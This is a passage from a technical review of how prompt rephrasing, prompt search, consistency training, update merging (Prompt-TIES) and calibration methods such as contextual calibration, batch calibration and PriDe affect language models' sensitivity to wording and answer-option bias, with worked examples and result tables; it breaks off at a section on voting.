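Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrase and Respond*, asked GPT-4 to rephrase and expand a question and then answer it in the same response. Their main example is "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" She was born in August, the eighth month, so the answer is yes. GPT-4 sometimes answered no, and its explanations suggest that it took an "even month" to mean one with an even number of days, whereas August has 31. A rewrite such as "Is the number of Mother Teresa's birth month, counting January as 1, divisible by 2?" leaves only one reading but requires the model to know the same fact.

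| Task | Original question | With rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person born on an even day? | 54.29% | 93.33% |
| Was this person born in an even month? | 58.10% | 83.96% |
| Join the last letters of four names | 21.36% | 86.82% |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 74.55% | 99.09% |
| Work out a date | 69.92% | 75.88% |
| Common-sense multiple choice | 84.09% | 85.45% |
| Find the first character of a Chinese idiom | 32.38% | 35.24% |

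Clearing up ambiguity does not explain all of these gains. A request to join the last letters of "Mia Mariana Marcos Xavier" is already clear, yet accuracy on such requests rose by 65 points. Telling the model to expand the question makes it write more before it answers, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra working, as with a chain of thought.

GPT-4 was also unlikely to lack the knowledge needed for the birthday questions, because it had supplied the names and dates itself. On the last two tasks in the table, where the questions were already clear, rephrasing added only three correct answers out of 220 and three out of 105, respectively.

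The method is somewhat sensitive to how its own instruction is worded. Across ten tasks, GPT-4 averaged 65.0 percent without rephrasing, 89.8 percent with the main instruction, and 87.2 to 89.0 percent with four paraphrases of it. On the four-name task, the paraphrases scored between 75.5 and 84.5 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for the main instruction.

In a two-step version, one model rewrites the question and another receives both the original and the rewrite. GPT-4's rewrites helped Vicuna 13B, a much weaker model, more than Vicuna's own did. But a clearer question did not give Vicuna the ability to join the last letters of two names, a task on which its accuracy rose only from 5.45 to 10.45 percent.

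### Later tests of rewriting

In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting a problem helps mainly when a model keeps changing its answer. Qwen 3 8B answered each mathematics problem twice, and twice more if the first two answers differed. The team sorted the problems by whether the two answers in either pair matched. They then collected new answers to the original problems and to simplified versions the model had written itself.

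| Problem set | First two answers agreed (original / rewritten) | Both pairs disagreed (original / rewritten) |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 63.4% / 61.1% | 4.1% / 27.8% |
| Gaokao | 87.3% / 85.8% | 20.0% / 58.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.2% / 93.4% | 33.3% / 68.3% |

Successful rewrites often spelled out a condition that the model had overlooked. Calculation errors tended to remain after rewriting. Some rewrites left out a quantity needed to solve the problem, but an instruction to keep the problem at full length made these omissions less common.

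Besides making the wording clearer, simplifying a problem may have raised accuracy by shortening the working enough to fit the tests' limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. Doubling that limit, without any rewriting, raised the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.3 to 76.2 percent, so many answers had probably run out of space.

Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, tested GPT-5 mini on chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 13.9 to 37.2 percent after another model rewrote the questions using background text. The researchers had removed the answers from this text, but they also showed the rewriting model the correct answer.

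Their example from another benchmark suggests why this matters. The original question asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, and the rewrite asks in which part of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers operate. That information isn't in the background text, so the hint about the spectrum probably came from the correct answer. A model judge discarded rewrites that gave away more than the original question did, but it could easily miss such a hint.

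The gain disappeared when the answering model had to rewrite the question and answer it in one pass. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that the two steps interfere with each other. A simpler explanation is that the answering model presumably had not seen the correct answer.

Rewriting can also put every question into the same form. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that, for models that read chest X-rays, rewriting each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" reduced the number of answers that changed under paraphrasing by 21 percent, with little effect on accuracy. This works when all the questions are of one type, but a general assistant has no single template to use.

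In document search, rewriting queries tends to help weaker systems and hurt stronger ones, according to *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025). A rewrite may add irrelevant or wrong details to a query that a strong system already handles well. By contrast, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gained more from rewriting than weaker models did, but each model in their study wrote its own rewrites, and GPT-4 wrote better ones.

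### Searching for a better prompt

A developer who has questions with known answers can search for a good prompt automatically. A program proposes several instructions, tests the model with each one, keeps the most accurate and creates new variants of them. APE, ProTeGi and OPRO are well-known methods of this type. As Deng and colleagues point out, repeating the search for every question would take a lot of computation, so developers use it to find one prompt for a whole task. *RASPRef* (2026) describes a variant that retrieves solutions to related problems and judges prompts by signals that don't require known answers, such as the consistency of the model's answers.

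The best prompt for a task may still be a bad one for a particular question. In this invented example, 1 means a correct answer.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Prompt search would choose wording 1, although question C fails only under that wording. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) measures how common this is with the following formula:

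interaction = 1 − (best minus worst accuracy over all questions) / (average of best minus worst result for each question)

In the example, the best and worst wordings differ by 0.25 in overall accuracy. On every question, at least one wording scores 1 and at least one scores 0, so the average gap per question is 1. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0.25 / 1 = 0.75, or 75 percent. It would be zero if one wording were the best on every question and another were the worst on every question.

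Across four fine-tuned models and 11 tasks, an average of 54 percent of the gap for a typical question came from how the wording and the question combined, not from some wordings being better overall. The share was above 70 percent for ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and only 15 percent for HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage. Prompt search should work better on HellaSwag, because a few wordings were bad for nearly all of its questions. The measure is sensitive to single failures, since one wrong answer among 15 wordings gives a question the largest possible gap.

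A wording that works well for one model may not suit another. When Sadrieh looked for the best single wording to train two small models on, it was the same for both on only about 30 percent of the datasets.

### Who checks that the meaning stays the same?

Rewriting a query can change what it asks for. *WeFair* (2026) gives the example of someone who searches a video app for "crepe cake" and has recently been watching videos of people eating. Adding "eating videos" fits what this person wants. Adding "how to make" fits older searches but changes the goal, and adding "dairy-free" introduces a requirement that nothing in the person's history supports.

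People can check a short list of instructions by hand, but not a new rewrite of every user's question, so developers often leave the checking to another model. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tests how well this works. Kaliutau changed one detail in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". In a second version, a model also reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four models then judged whether each version kept the original meaning. The table shows how often they wrongly said it did.

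| Judge | Only the detail changed | Other sentences also reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The judges missed the same change much more often when the surrounding text also differed. In one case, DeepSeek identified a change from "often" to "always" but described it as minor and approved the passage. The checklist of details to examine, such as certainty, frequency, negation and cause, prevented most of these errors.

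A stricter judge may also reject good rewrites. With the checklist, GLM accepted 69 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed. The test did not include full rewrites that preserved the meaning, so it doesn't show how many of those GLM would reject with the checklist.

### Training a model to ignore the wording

Even ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen 3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search request. Each training run used a single instruction, and the tests used paraphrases of it. Fine-tuning reduced the spread in performance between paraphrases by 54 to 71 percent for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It did not reliably change the spread for the model with 8 billion, which was much less sensitive before fine-tuning.

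Training on many wordings of each example is the simplest way to go further. It also makes the model less likely to depend on one format, as the game-playing models did in the study by Aissi and colleagues.

Consistency training adds a penalty when two wordings of a question lead to different output probabilities. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

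Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i under the two wordings. If one wording gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.086. If both wordings give "Canberra" 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.8, the penalty is zero, even though the model prefers the wrong answer.

The penalty therefore has to be combined with training on correct answers. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that without this training, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question and its accuracy fell to chance level. The combination can work well against noise in users' requests. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which it recovered much of the performance lost when requests contained synonyms, paraphrases or phrases that sound alike.

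Contrastive training works on the model's internal vectors, which otherwise tend to group prompts by form instead of meaning. Let h be the vector for one wording of an example, h⁺ the vector for another wording of it, and h⁻ the vector for a different example. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

L = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a small constant such as 0.05, and the sum runs over the different examples. With one different example, the loss is 0.13 if h has a similarity of 0.9 to the other wording and 0.8 to the different example. Swapping these two similarities raises the loss to 2.13.

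*RoParQ* (2025) describes training a model to check its consistency in its written reasoning by restating the question, writing a paraphrase and verifying that it would choose the same option for both.

### Merging conflicting updates

Sadrieh compared these approaches with a new one that changes how training combines the wordings. For each wording, training computes how much to raise or lower each parameter (adjustable number) in the model. Ordinary training averages these changes, so opposite ones partly cancel out.

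In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions for 57 percent of the parameters, and averaging the updates reduced their size by about a fifth. The conflict rate was 63 percent for the trainable parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, and Sadrieh did not measure it for the Qwen models. Both rates are well below the 94 percent expected if the directions were random for five wordings, a typical number in this training data. The updates were mostly similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54.

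The new method, Prompt-TIES, first sets the smallest 20 percent of each wording's updates to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the sizes of the positive and negative updates separately and picks the direction with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the updates in that direction. The following invented example has five parameters and three wordings.

| Parameter | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Ordinary average | Prompt-TIES |
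|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| B | −4 | 3 | −5 | −2 | −4.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 4 | −6 | −0.33 | −6 |
| E | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.5 |

The first step removes the updates of 1 from wording 1, −1 from wording 2 and −2 from wording 3. For parameter B, the negative updates, −4 and −5, have a combined size of 9 and the positive one is 3, so the method averages the negative ones. For parameter D, the method keeps wording 3's update because it is larger, although the other two have the opposite sign. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes updates at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

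Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. The first number in the table is the average score, from 0 to 100, for how closely the model's text matches the correct answer. The second is the variance between wordings of the same question, excluding questions that the model fails under every wording, since consistent failure would otherwise count as stability.

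| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 48.07 / 0.149 | 52.11 / 0.133 | 63.77 / 0.036 | 58.49 / 0.033 |
| Many wordings, shuffled | 52.19 / 0.114 | 54.76 / 0.124 | 65.76 / 0.031 | 59.87 / 0.033 |
| Many wordings, grouped by example | 50.40 / 0.119 | 54.66 / 0.111 | 64.00 / 0.034 | 56.09 / 0.034 |
| Consistency penalty | 52.09 / 0.124 | 51.11 / 0.142 | 65.45 / 0.022 | 56.93 / 0.036 |
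| Contrastive training | 50.99 / 0.119 | 54.47 / 0.130 | 64.32 / 0.034 | 59.40 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.02 / 0.067 | 54.08 / 0.056 | 64.26 / 0.026 | 54.96 / 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.12 / 0.063 | 53.99 / 0.056 | 63.69 / 0.029 | 54.59 / 0.033 |

Prompt-TIES uses the same grouped batches as the third row. Compared with that row, it lowered the variance by 44 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and 50 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B, while the average score fell by only 0.4 and 0.6 points. Shuffling the wordings gave the highest score for three of the four models but reduced the variance much less. The thesis says merging is also the most accurate method for Qwen 3 0.6B, but shuffling scored slightly higher in its results.

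Merging had no clear advantage for the two larger models. Sadrieh trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices. Sadrieh suggests that updates to these matrices cannot be merged number by number. Model size could also be the reason, since the smaller models were trained without LoRA.

The choice of scoring method matters even more. When Sadrieh ranked the possible answers by probability instead of scoring the written text, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by only 11 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and 2 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B, again compared with the grouped batches. Sadrieh argues that ranking hides changes in what a model writes, which is what users see. But Llama's variance was higher under ranking than with written text, so there was plenty of variance to reduce. Merging may have stabilised how the models expressed their answers more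 than which answer they preferred.

The consistency penalty gave the lowest variance for Llama 3.1 8B but the highest for both Qwen models. For the Llama models, it brought the output probabilities closer together on the training tasks but not on new ones. Contrastive training strongly aligned the internal vectors at the end of the correct answer, but not at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write. When Sadrieh trained the two small models to align the vectors there instead, the alignment improved, but the variance did not fall, and the score for Qwen 3 0.6B dropped by 4.4 points.

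### Errors that every wording shares

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" is already clear without a rewrite. Suppose a model associates Australia so strongly with Sydney that three wordings of this question produce the context vectors (0.9, 1.0), (0.8, 1.1) and (0.85, 1.0). With the token vectors from the first section, "Canberra" scores 2.8, 2.7 and 2.7, while "Sydney" scores higher each time, at 2.9, 3.0 and 2.85. With these token vectors, a rewording can put "Canberra" ahead only if it makes the first number of the context vector larger than the second.

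Asking for "the purpose-built capital of Australia" might do that, but whoever adds this detail must already know something about the answer. Similarly, if a model has never learned a fact, a rewrite can help it find the right document, but the fact then comes from the document.

Training on many wordings can also make answers consistent without making them correct. Sadrieh compared two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one trained with shuffled wordings and one made with Prompt-TIES, on six questions that the first had answered especially inconsistently. The Prompt-TIES version gave the same answer under every wording for four of the six questions, but one of those four answers was wrong.

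Stable answers are also a poor sign that no correction is needed. On OlympiadBench, Lin and colleagues found that even on problems where the model's first two answers agreed, more than a third of new answers were wrong. Rewriting those problems made the results slightly worse.

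## What does reranking or recalibrating tokens correct?

Calibration corrects an error when a model leans towards one answer whatever the question, and the right answer is close behind. Reranking reorders the candidates by another score, so what it corrects depends on how good that score is. Unlike rephrasing, both methods usually leave the user's question alone and work on the model's output. (Statisticians also use "calibration" for matching a model's confidence to how often it is right, which is a different aim.)

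### Preferences that do not depend on the question

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found three such preferences in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, when the prompt contained a few solved examples. GPT-3 favoured words that are common in its training data. When sorting texts evenly divided among 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It also favoured answers that were frequent among the examples, and answers near the end of the prompt. When the examples were three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 called nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative.

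In multiple-choice tests, models can favour an option letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on MMLU and two other benchmarks in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On a sample in which each letter was right equally often, Llama 30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. Its accuracy on MMLU was 53.1 percent with the options in their original order. It rose to 68.2 percent when every right answer was moved to A and fell to 41.2 percent when every right answer was moved to D.

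### The letter "A" or the first option?

A model that often chooses A may be biased toward the letter or toward the first option, and most tests cannot distinguish the two. *PageRecall* (2026), for example, describes a question-answering system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions, but D was always the last option.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 was biased toward certain letters or certain positions. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that "B" could label an option in any position. In another they removed the letters, and the model wrote out the option it chose. They measured how much accuracy varied with the label or position of the right answer. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so GPT-3.5 was mainly biased toward certain letters.

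Llama 30B, by contrast, still clearly favored certain positions without the letters. For Llama 2 70B, the variation on MMLU rose slightly, perhaps because a letter preference and a position preference had partly cancelled each other out. Removing the letters also lowered most models' accuracy, so it is a poor remedy.

In some later models, the preference looks more like one for position than for a particular letter. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the moral of a fable from five options. Llama 3.3 70B chose the second option 25.5 percent of the time, although it was right for about 21 percent of the fables. DeepSeek V3 chose the last option 14.3 percent of the time, although it was right for about 20 percent. Both tendencies remained when numbers replaced the letters. GPT-4o chose the five options about equally often.

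Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on MMLU by moving every right answer to A, then B, C and D. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst placement. The last column gives the largest difference in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese or Spanish when the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | English, immediate answer | English, step by step | Largest gap in another language |
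|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

The preference therefore persists, though it is usually small in English when the model reasons first. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less of it, but this is only roughly true of immediate answers, since Qwen 3 235B had a larger gap than the 8-billion-parameter version (6.6 points). The letters were always in alphabetical order, so these gaps could come from a preference for certain letters or for certain positions.

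### Contextual calibration: dividing by an empty question

Zhao and colleagues proposed a simple correction in 2021. The software first replaces the question with an empty input, such as "N/A", and keeps the rest of the prompt. Any preference the model still shows must come from the prompt or from its training. The software then divides:

adjusted score of an answer = P(answer | real question) / P(answer | empty input)

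Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45 on the real question, and 0.60 and 0.40 on the empty one. The adjusted scores are 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92 for "yes" and 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.13 for "no". The answer changes to "no" because "yes" was less probable on the real question than on the empty one.

Recalibration changes the answer only if that answer's lead on the real question is smaller than its lead on the empty one. Here "yes" leads by a factor of 1.22 on the real question and 1.5 on the empty one, so the answer switches to "no". If the model had given "yes" 0.65 and "no" 0.35 on the real question, the factor would have been 1.86, and "yes" would have stayed ahead.

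For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics from 43.9 to 73.9 percent with no examples in the prompt, and from 79.1 to 84.3 percent with eight. On a few tasks where examples had already raised accuracy, the correction left accuracy unchanged or lowered it slightly.

The method also works when the model writes its own answer, but Zhao and colleagues then adjusted only the first token, because it almost determined GPT-3's later tokens. Subtracting the empty-input probabilities worked better here than dividing by them. They do not explain why, but very rare tokens are a likely reason. Division ranks an irrelevant token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 (a ratio of 10) above a good answer that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 (a ratio of 4), while subtraction ranks the good answer far higher. On short factual questions, calibration raised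 the largest model's accuracy from 23.5 to 30.1 percent when the prompt had no examples, but brought no gain when it had four or eight.

The method assumes that an empty input is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where it isn't. In a test called QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The empty version has "N/A" in place of both the question and the sentence. The model then leans towards "yes" because the two texts match, not because of its usual preferences.

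Suppose the model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2 on the empty input, and 0.7 and 0.3 on a real pair for which "yes" is right. Dividing the real pair's scores by the empty input's scores gives 0.88 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", so the correct answer becomes a wrong one. For PaLM 2-S, a small model from Google, contextual calibration lowered accuracy on QNLI from 81.20 to 56.86 percent. Using random words from the test data as the empty input gave 65.62 percent, still lower than with no correction.

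Even on tasks that suit the method, accuracy depends on the choice of empty input. On film reviews, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy of 66.5 percent without calibration, 69.1 percent with "the" as the empty input and 79.4 percent with "the man." They settled on averaging three inputs.

### Batch calibration: dividing by the average question

Zhou and colleagues estimate the model's preference for each answer using real questions instead of an empty input. They average the probability the model gives that answer over a batch of questions. The method needs no correct answers and no extra runs of the model, and about ten questions were enough for a good estimate.

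| Average accuracy on 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.20% | 75.16% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.39% | 77.83% |
| Batch calibration | 74.41% | 81.09% |

The tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. Many involve pairs of texts, for which an empty input is least likely to be neutral, so the comparison puts contextual calibration at a disadvantage.

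Batch calibration assumes that an uneven average is caused by bias in the model. With two possible answers, dividing by the average makes the answer "yes" only if the probability of "yes" is above the batch's average. Suppose the right answer to four questions is "yes", and the model gives it probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. All four answers are correct before calibration. The average is 0.75, so calibration changes the last two to "no".

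A company that checks mostly harmless messages for fraud would have this problem, because "harmless" is usually the correct answer. An uneven mix may also explain some of the losses Zhou and colleagues report. On two tests of whether texts are paraphrases, batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about three points. Zhou and colleagues suggest tuning the strength of the correction on a few hundred questions with known answers, where these exist. On PaLM 2-S, this raised average accuracy further, from 74.3 to 75.3 percent.

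### PriDe: estimating the preference for letters

Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe for multiple-choice questions. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

P(letter | question) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option beside it

To separate the effect of the letters from that of the options, the software rearranges the options until each has appeared once beside every letter. It then averages each letter's log probabilities across these arrangements. Every option contributes equally to every letter's average, so any remaining difference between the averages is due to the letters.

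A model answers a question with two options, Sydney and Canberra. With Sydney as A and Canberra as B, it gives A 0.61 and B 0.39, so it answers Sydney. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.78 and B 0.22. Averaging the logarithms for each letter is the same as taking the geometric mean, which is √(0.61 × 0.78) = 0.69 for A and √(0.39 × 0.22) = 0.29 for B. Scaled to add up to 1, the model's preference for each letter is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. Dividing the first set of probabilities by these preferences gives 0.61 / 0.70 = 0.87 for Sydney and 0.39 / 0.30 = 1.30 for Canberra, so the corrected answer is Canberra. The model first answered Sydney because its preference for the letter A was stronger than its preference for Canberra.

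Estimating the preference this way takes four runs of the model for a four-option question. To save computation, PriDe estimates it on a small share of the questions, such as 5 percent, and applies the average to the others, which need only one run each. Because each letter always appears in the same position, the estimate covers the effects of letter and position together, and the correction doesn't require separating them.

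On average over the 20 models, PriDe made accuracy more even across answer letters and usually raised it slightly. The changes were modest. The model had usually been unsure of the answers PriDe replaced, and the new answer had usually ranked first or second originally.

The averaging step assumes that the preference is much the same for every question. Suppose a model's letter preference is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B on history questions, and the reverse on chemistry questions. The average over both subjects is 0.5 for each letter, so dividing by it changes nothing. Estimating the preference on history alone makes the chemistry answers worse. Zheng and colleagues found small losses of accuracy when they estimated the preference on one kind of question and applied it to a very different kind.

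Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, provide evidence that much of the sensitivity to option order is of this varying kind. When they rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost equally accurate wherever the right answer was placed (a standard deviation of 0.42 points), yet 22.5 percent of its answers changed. A single position preference estimated over the whole test would be nearly uniform for this model, so adjusting for it could correct very little. Some of the changes may come from random variation in the commercial service, which they checked for only on a small sample.

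Rotation can also change the meaning of options that refer to others, as when "all of the above" moves from D to A. In the same MMLU sample, "all of the above" or a similar option was the right answer to 41 questions, and in 37 of them it was option D.

PriDe also does not remove preferences for the content of an option. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examines questions on which a well-known wrong option competes with an obscure right one. A correction based on each option's popularity raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points. PriDe is poorly suited to this problem because an option's popularity does not depend on the letter beside it. But a penalty on popularity should do well on questions chosen because a popular option is wrong, and it could lower accuracy where the popular option is right.

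### Correcting for competing spellings

Competition between spellings, as in the Saint Petersburg example, also affects choices among fixed options. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. The model may give most of the probability to "bathtub", which is a sensible answer but isn't an option. That leaves very little for "whirlpool bath", which can then lose to a more common word such as "puddle".

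Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short, uninformative text such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

| Option | After the question | After "the answer is:" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 10 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 200 |

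With these invented numbers, "puddle" has the higher probability, but the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" far more. The arithmetic is the same as in contextual calibration, but the method applies to whole answers of any wording, which may change from question to question. Unlike Yeom and colleagues' approach to Saint Basil's Cathedral, it does not add up the probabilities of different spellings, so it needs a list of options to choose from. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) adapts it to a task where the model writes its answer in a restricted format.

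For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenbookQA, a science test, from 33.2 to 58.0 percent, but lowered accuracy on the easier part of ARC from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. The correction assumes that an option's general probability is unrelated to whether it is right, which is often false on easy science questions. Suppose the question is what clouds are made of. "Water" has a probability of 0.3 after the question and 0.05 without it, a ratio of 6. "Mercury vapour" has probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.00001, a ratio of 20, so the correction selects the wrong answer.

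Holtzman and colleagues also tested whether competition between wordings caused the low scores of uncorrected probabilities. They reversed the questions so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each option instead of scoring the options themselves, which removes the competition. They conclude that competition was the main reason for the low scores, but their results support this only weakly. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, reversing the questions changed uncorrected accuracy by between −1.6 and +4.0 points, with an average gain of about 0.7. The reversed sentences may have been less natural, which could hide part of the effect.

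### Reasoning models and hidden probabilities

All four corrections date from 2021 to 2023, when researchers commonly read an answer directly from the model's probabilities. When a model reasons first, the reasoning usually determines the answer token, so these corrections can change little. If the model gives C a probability of 0.999 and A 0.001, dividing out a two-to-one preference for A still leaves C far ahead, even if C is wrong.

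Any bias would have to act earlier. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's initial belief affects both its reasoning and how it uses that reasoning, and that the effect is hard to correct when the model is confidently wrong. Few studies seem to test calibration directly on models with long reasoning.

Reasoning can also reduce sensitivity to the position of answer options, though unevenly. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the gaps between positions for most models, and that DeepSeek V3.2 had even smaller gaps in its long reasoning mode. Hanna and Feng found that reasoning lowered the standard deviation across positions for Llama 3.1 8B from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but 53.3 percent of its answers still changed when the options moved, compared with 54.7 percent without reasoning. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share of changed answers fell from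 20 to 13 percent.

Many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities that these corrections need. When Marcuzzo and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, enough to include every option letter. The interfaces for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two reasoning models they tested returned none. *GYROval* (2026) says access to probabilities is still rare and concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for services that return only text.

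One can also estimate the probabilities by sampling, as Zheng and colleagues did for GPT-3.5 with 100 answers per prompt, but this is expensive and imprecise. When two answers both have probabilities near 0.5, the estimated lead has a standard error of about ten percentage points, as large as the lead that calibration reversed in the "yes" and "no" example. An option that never appears in the sample gets an estimated probability of zero, which PriDe cannot use because it takes the logarithm of each probability.

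### Reranking with a separate scorer

Calibration uses only the model's own probabilities, as does Peng and colleagues' penalty for tokens in the same cluster as higher-ranked ones. Other methods use a second model to score the candidates that the first model proposes. The software then picks the highest-scoring candidate or combines each score with the candidate's original probability.

Single tokens are difficult to score this way. In answer to a request for black and white animals, "P" could begin "Panda", "Penguin" or "Parrot". Its value depends on what the first model would write next:

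value of "P" = sum over all answers of P(answer | "P") × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not)

If the answering model continues "P" with "Panda" half of the time, "Penguin" a fifth of the time and wrong animals otherwise, the value of "P" is 0.7. Under greedy decoding the value is 1, because the model always writes "Panda". With a different model that always writes "Parrot", it would be 0. The scorer would therefore have to predict how the answering model continues each token, as well as know about animals. It is easier to let the answering model complete every candidate and then score the complete answers, but that takes 50 completions for 50 candidates.

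Complete answers can be hard to judge separately too. Hanna and Feng had each model rate each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, which rules out any effect of option order. Compared with choosing from the full list, accuracy on MMLU rose by about one point for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and fell by three points for Llama 3.1 8B and seven for Qwen 2.5 7B. The two smaller models gave so many equal ratings that about a fifth of their results depended on how the software broke ties. On the 78 questions with an option such as "all of the above", GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 53.8 percent when it rated options separately and 75.6 percent when it chose from the full list.

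Here the scorer was the same model that would otherwise have chosen the answer, so scoring added no new knowledge. A separately trained scorer may know more, but it has its own biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures these in reward models, which predict human ratings. On arithmetic problems with four options, accuracy varied with the position of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points for an older reward model and between 7.6 and 17.2 for four newer ones. Removing the internal directions linked to position reduced the standard deviation to 4.3 points for the older model but hardly changed it for some of the newer ones.

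Reranking can promote only candidates already on the list, even with a perfect scorer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correct start of the answer was among the likely candidates in 43 percent of the errors that Sok and colleagues examined. A longer list would include more right answers, but also more wrong ones that the scorer might rank too high.

The scorer also has to be right where the first model is wrong. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.1. Calibration would put Canberra first only if it found that the model favors "Sydney" over "Canberra" by more than nine to one regardless of the question. PriDe corrects a preference for particular option letters, so it would not change the answer if the model chose Sydney beside every letter. A second language model that learned the same association from similar text would also put Sydney first,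 whereas a scorer that can look up Australia in an encyclopedia would put Canberra first.

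## Does a vote over several answers remove the bias?

Voting cancels errors that vary at random between attempts, but it strengthens an error that most attempts share. Varying the wording of the prompt can reduce errors that depend on one phrasing. Test results vary on how much this helps, and the benefit seems to depend on the task and on the quality of the extra prompts.

### How a vote works

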